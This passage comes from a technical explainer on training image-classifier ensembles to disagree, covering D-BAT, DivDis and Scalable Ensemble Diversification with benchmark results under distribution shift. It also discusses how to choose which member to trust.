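Sample Diversity raised accuracy on the corrupted pictures by 3.6 points, well above the variation between runs, and lowered it on ordinary ones by only 0.3 points. This seems to contradict the results for large networks, but the experiments differ in two ways. Sample Diversity trains members to disagree about noise pictures, which have no right answer, so members can disagree without becoming less sure about any real picture. The networks were also much smaller. A ResNet-20 has roughly 0.3 million weights, compared with about 11 million for a ResNet-18.

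The benefit differed in other settings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Sample Diversity raised a deep ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images from 30.0% to 30.6% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 72.6% to 70.8%.

The choice of unfamiliar pictures also mattered. In a CIFAR-10 ensemble whose members shared their lower layers, requiring disagreement on noise raised accuracy under severe corruption from 52.3% to 54.5%. When TinyImageNet photographs replaced the noise, accuracy was 52.0%. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that an endless supply of new noise works better than a limited set of photographs. Another possibility is that training on noise helps mainly with noisy pictures, which make up part of CIFAR-10-C. Because these accuracies are averaged over all corruptions, we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

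### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Noise and inputs close to the training data may not resemble the data the ensemble is later used on. If unlabelled examples of that later data are available, the ensemble members can be trained to disagree on those instead.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with a method called D-BAT, which trains the members one after another. With two classes, such as cow and camel, it works as follows:

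1. Train the first network on the labelled data in the usual way.
2. For each unlabelled picture, calculate the probability d that the first network and a second one would give different answers if each picked a class at random according to its own probabilities. This is d = p₁(cow) × p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) × p₂(cow).
3. Train the second network to minimise its loss on the labelled data plus α × the average of −log d on the unlabelled data, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

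Suppose the first network relies on the background and gives "camel" a probability of 0.9 for a cow on sand. If the second network does the same, d is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If it gives "cow" 0.9, d is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. The second network must still classify the labelled cows on grass and camels on sand correctly, so it can't reverse the background rule everywhere. By using the animal's shape, it can classify those images correctly and still disagree with the first network about the cow on sand.

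With more than two classes, D-BAT keeps one network's predicted class separate and groups all the others into a second class. Each additional network must disagree with all the earlier ones.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested ensembles of two on Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset on which ID accuracy was such a poor guide to OOD accuracy.

| | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled slides from another hospital | D-BAT, unlabelled slides from the test hospital |
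|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two networks | 80.3% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Ensemble of both | 80.9% | 85.9% | 91.9% |

With D-BAT, using unlabelled slides from the test hospital raised the ensemble's accuracy by 11 points, and using slides from a third hospital raised it by 5. In both cases, the better of the two networks was more accurate alone than the ensemble, so most of the benefit came from finding a better network, not from averaging two different ones. On OfficeHome's pictures of everyday objects, D-BAT improved the ensemble by less than a point.

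The unlabelled data must contain new combinations of features, such as cows on sand. Pagliardini and colleagues prove for a simplified case that the second network then learns exactly the feature the first one ignored. The method can fail if the unlabelled data are too easy to tell apart from the training data. For example, if the training pictures are photographs and the unlabelled ones are all drawings, the second network could keep the background rule for photographs and reverse it for drawings. It would then satisfy the objective without learning the animal's shape.

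Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, take a similar approach with DivDis, a single network with several output heads that share its lower layers. It has four steps, the first three of which happen together:

1. Train every head to classify the labelled data.
2. Make the heads' predictions on unlabelled target data as independent of one another as possible. For each pair of heads, this means minimising the mutual information Σ P(a, b) log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], where P(a, b) is the estimated probability that one head predicts class a and the other predicts class b.
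3. Keep each head's overall mix of predicted classes close to the expected one, so that no head gives the same answer for every target picture.
4. Obtain labels for a few target pictures on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The second step requires the heads' answers to be independent rather than opposite, because a head that always contradicts another uses the same feature. With two equally common classes, the mutual information between two heads' answers is log 2, about 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. D-BAT's penalty, by contrast, is lowest when the answers are always opposite, so it relies on the labelled data to prevent one model from simply reversing the other's answers.

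Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training set had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. All the ensembles had two members or heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with target labels | 36.0% |
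| DivDis | 82.4% |

Target labels were useful for choosing a head only when training had produced one that recognised the birds independently of the background. Neither member of the ordinary ensemble had learnt to do this, so the labels hardly helped it.

DivDis does not always succeed. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

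Methods that use unlabelled target data have an advantage over ordinary ensembles even if they don't encourage disagreement. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared DivDis with five other methods that use such data. On Camelyon17, DivDis was 90.4% accurate and the best of the others was 86.7% accurate, but DivDis also needed some target labels to choose its head.

The members of a D-BAT or DivDis ensemble all learn to fit the same labelled data, so their ID disagreement rate can be near zero, like that of an ordinary ensemble, even when training has made them use different features.

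### Doing without separate unlabelled data

Often nobody knows what the shifted data will look like. Rubinstein and colleagues adapted D-BAT to this situation in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. Their method applies D-BAT's penalty to the training pictures themselves, but gives each picture the weight

weight = ensemble's loss on the picture / (average loss in the batch)²

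Pictures that the ensemble classifies confidently and correctly have a loss near zero, so they get almost no weight. This avoids much of the conflict that harmed large networks when the pressure to disagree applied to every picture. The denominator keeps the weights small early in training, when most losses are high. For example, a picture with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 once the average has fallen to 0.5.

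To make the method practical for ImageNet, Rubinstein and colleagues applied the penalty to one random pair of members at a time and trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network. The table shows the accuracy of the averaged predictions on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A single network classified 37.9% of them correctly.

| Ensemble | Five members | 50 members |
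|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| Varied training settings | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| DivDis, with ImageNet-R as unlabelled data | 36.3% | – |
| D-BAT, with ImageNet-R as unlabelled data | 37.8% | – |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification | 43.0% | 50.6% |

With five members, the new method beat the ordinary ensemble by 3.1 points, while D-BAT and DivDis did worse than ordinary training. ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions, so it may have been unsuitable for teaching networks to disagree about difficult photographs. The gain may not come entirely from the penalty, since Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that using random subsets of members sometimes increased diversity and improved performance on its own.

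The same method can produce very different amounts of ID disagreement depending on its settings, and settings that are good for detecting a shift can be very bad for classification. The version that best detected photographs from iNaturalist and OpenImages, whose classes are not in ImageNet, predicted an average of 1.36 different classes per ImageNet picture and 4.68 per iNaturalist picture. The version that best detected corrupted pictures predicted an average of 5.00 different classes per picture even on ordinary ImageNet, so its five members practically never agreed. At most one of them could then be right about any picture, which limits their average accuracy to about 20%.

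*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for satellite images that attaches five small heads to a fixed, pretrained network. The heads learn to classify clean pictures correctly and to disagree, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, on blurred copies of the training pictures. The method has been tested only on detecting unfamiliar pictures, not on accuracy under shift.

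Anumasa and colleagues chose blur by checking where five separately trained networks already disagreed. Strong blur preserved the broad layout of the scene but raised the mutual information between the networks' predictions and the choice of network from 0.023 to 0.288. Three networks with five heads each then detected pictures from two other aerial-image collections at least as well as a deep ensemble of five networks, and used about 38% fewer parameters.

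### Choosing between members that disagree

After training produces ensemble members that disagree under distribution shift, someone still has to decide which to trust. The disagreement doesn't show which member is right, and averaging their outputs may only produce a low-confidence prediction.

A few labels can be enough to choose between two members, especially if they are for pictures on which the members disagree. In a task with two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing members is right, so each of these labels is evidence for one of them. Suppose one member is right on 80% of the disagreements. Labelling one randomly chosen disagreement would identify the better member 80% of the time, labelling five would do so 94% of the time, and labelling 15 over 99%. If the members disagree on only a fifth of all pictures, labelling pictures at random would take about five times as many labels.

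In experiments where a shortcut predicted every training label, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with four target labels outperformed two methods that retrained a network with 128 target labels. They chose the pictures with the largest disagreements for labeling, which uses labels efficiently but may not give a representative sample. Choosing pictures at random is less efficient, but people can label them before training has finished.

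One can also choose a member without target labels by checking which parts of a picture affect its prediction. Lee and colleagues used training pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit and vehicle always indicated the same class. A map of the important pixels showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person who knew the task was to recognise vehicles could pick the right head from a single picture.

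Either way, the choice depends on information that the members' disagreement doesn't contain, and it may suit only one kind of shift. For example, labelled pictures of cows on sand would favour a network that uses the animal's shape, but that network would be the wrong choice for the foggy pictures described earlier.
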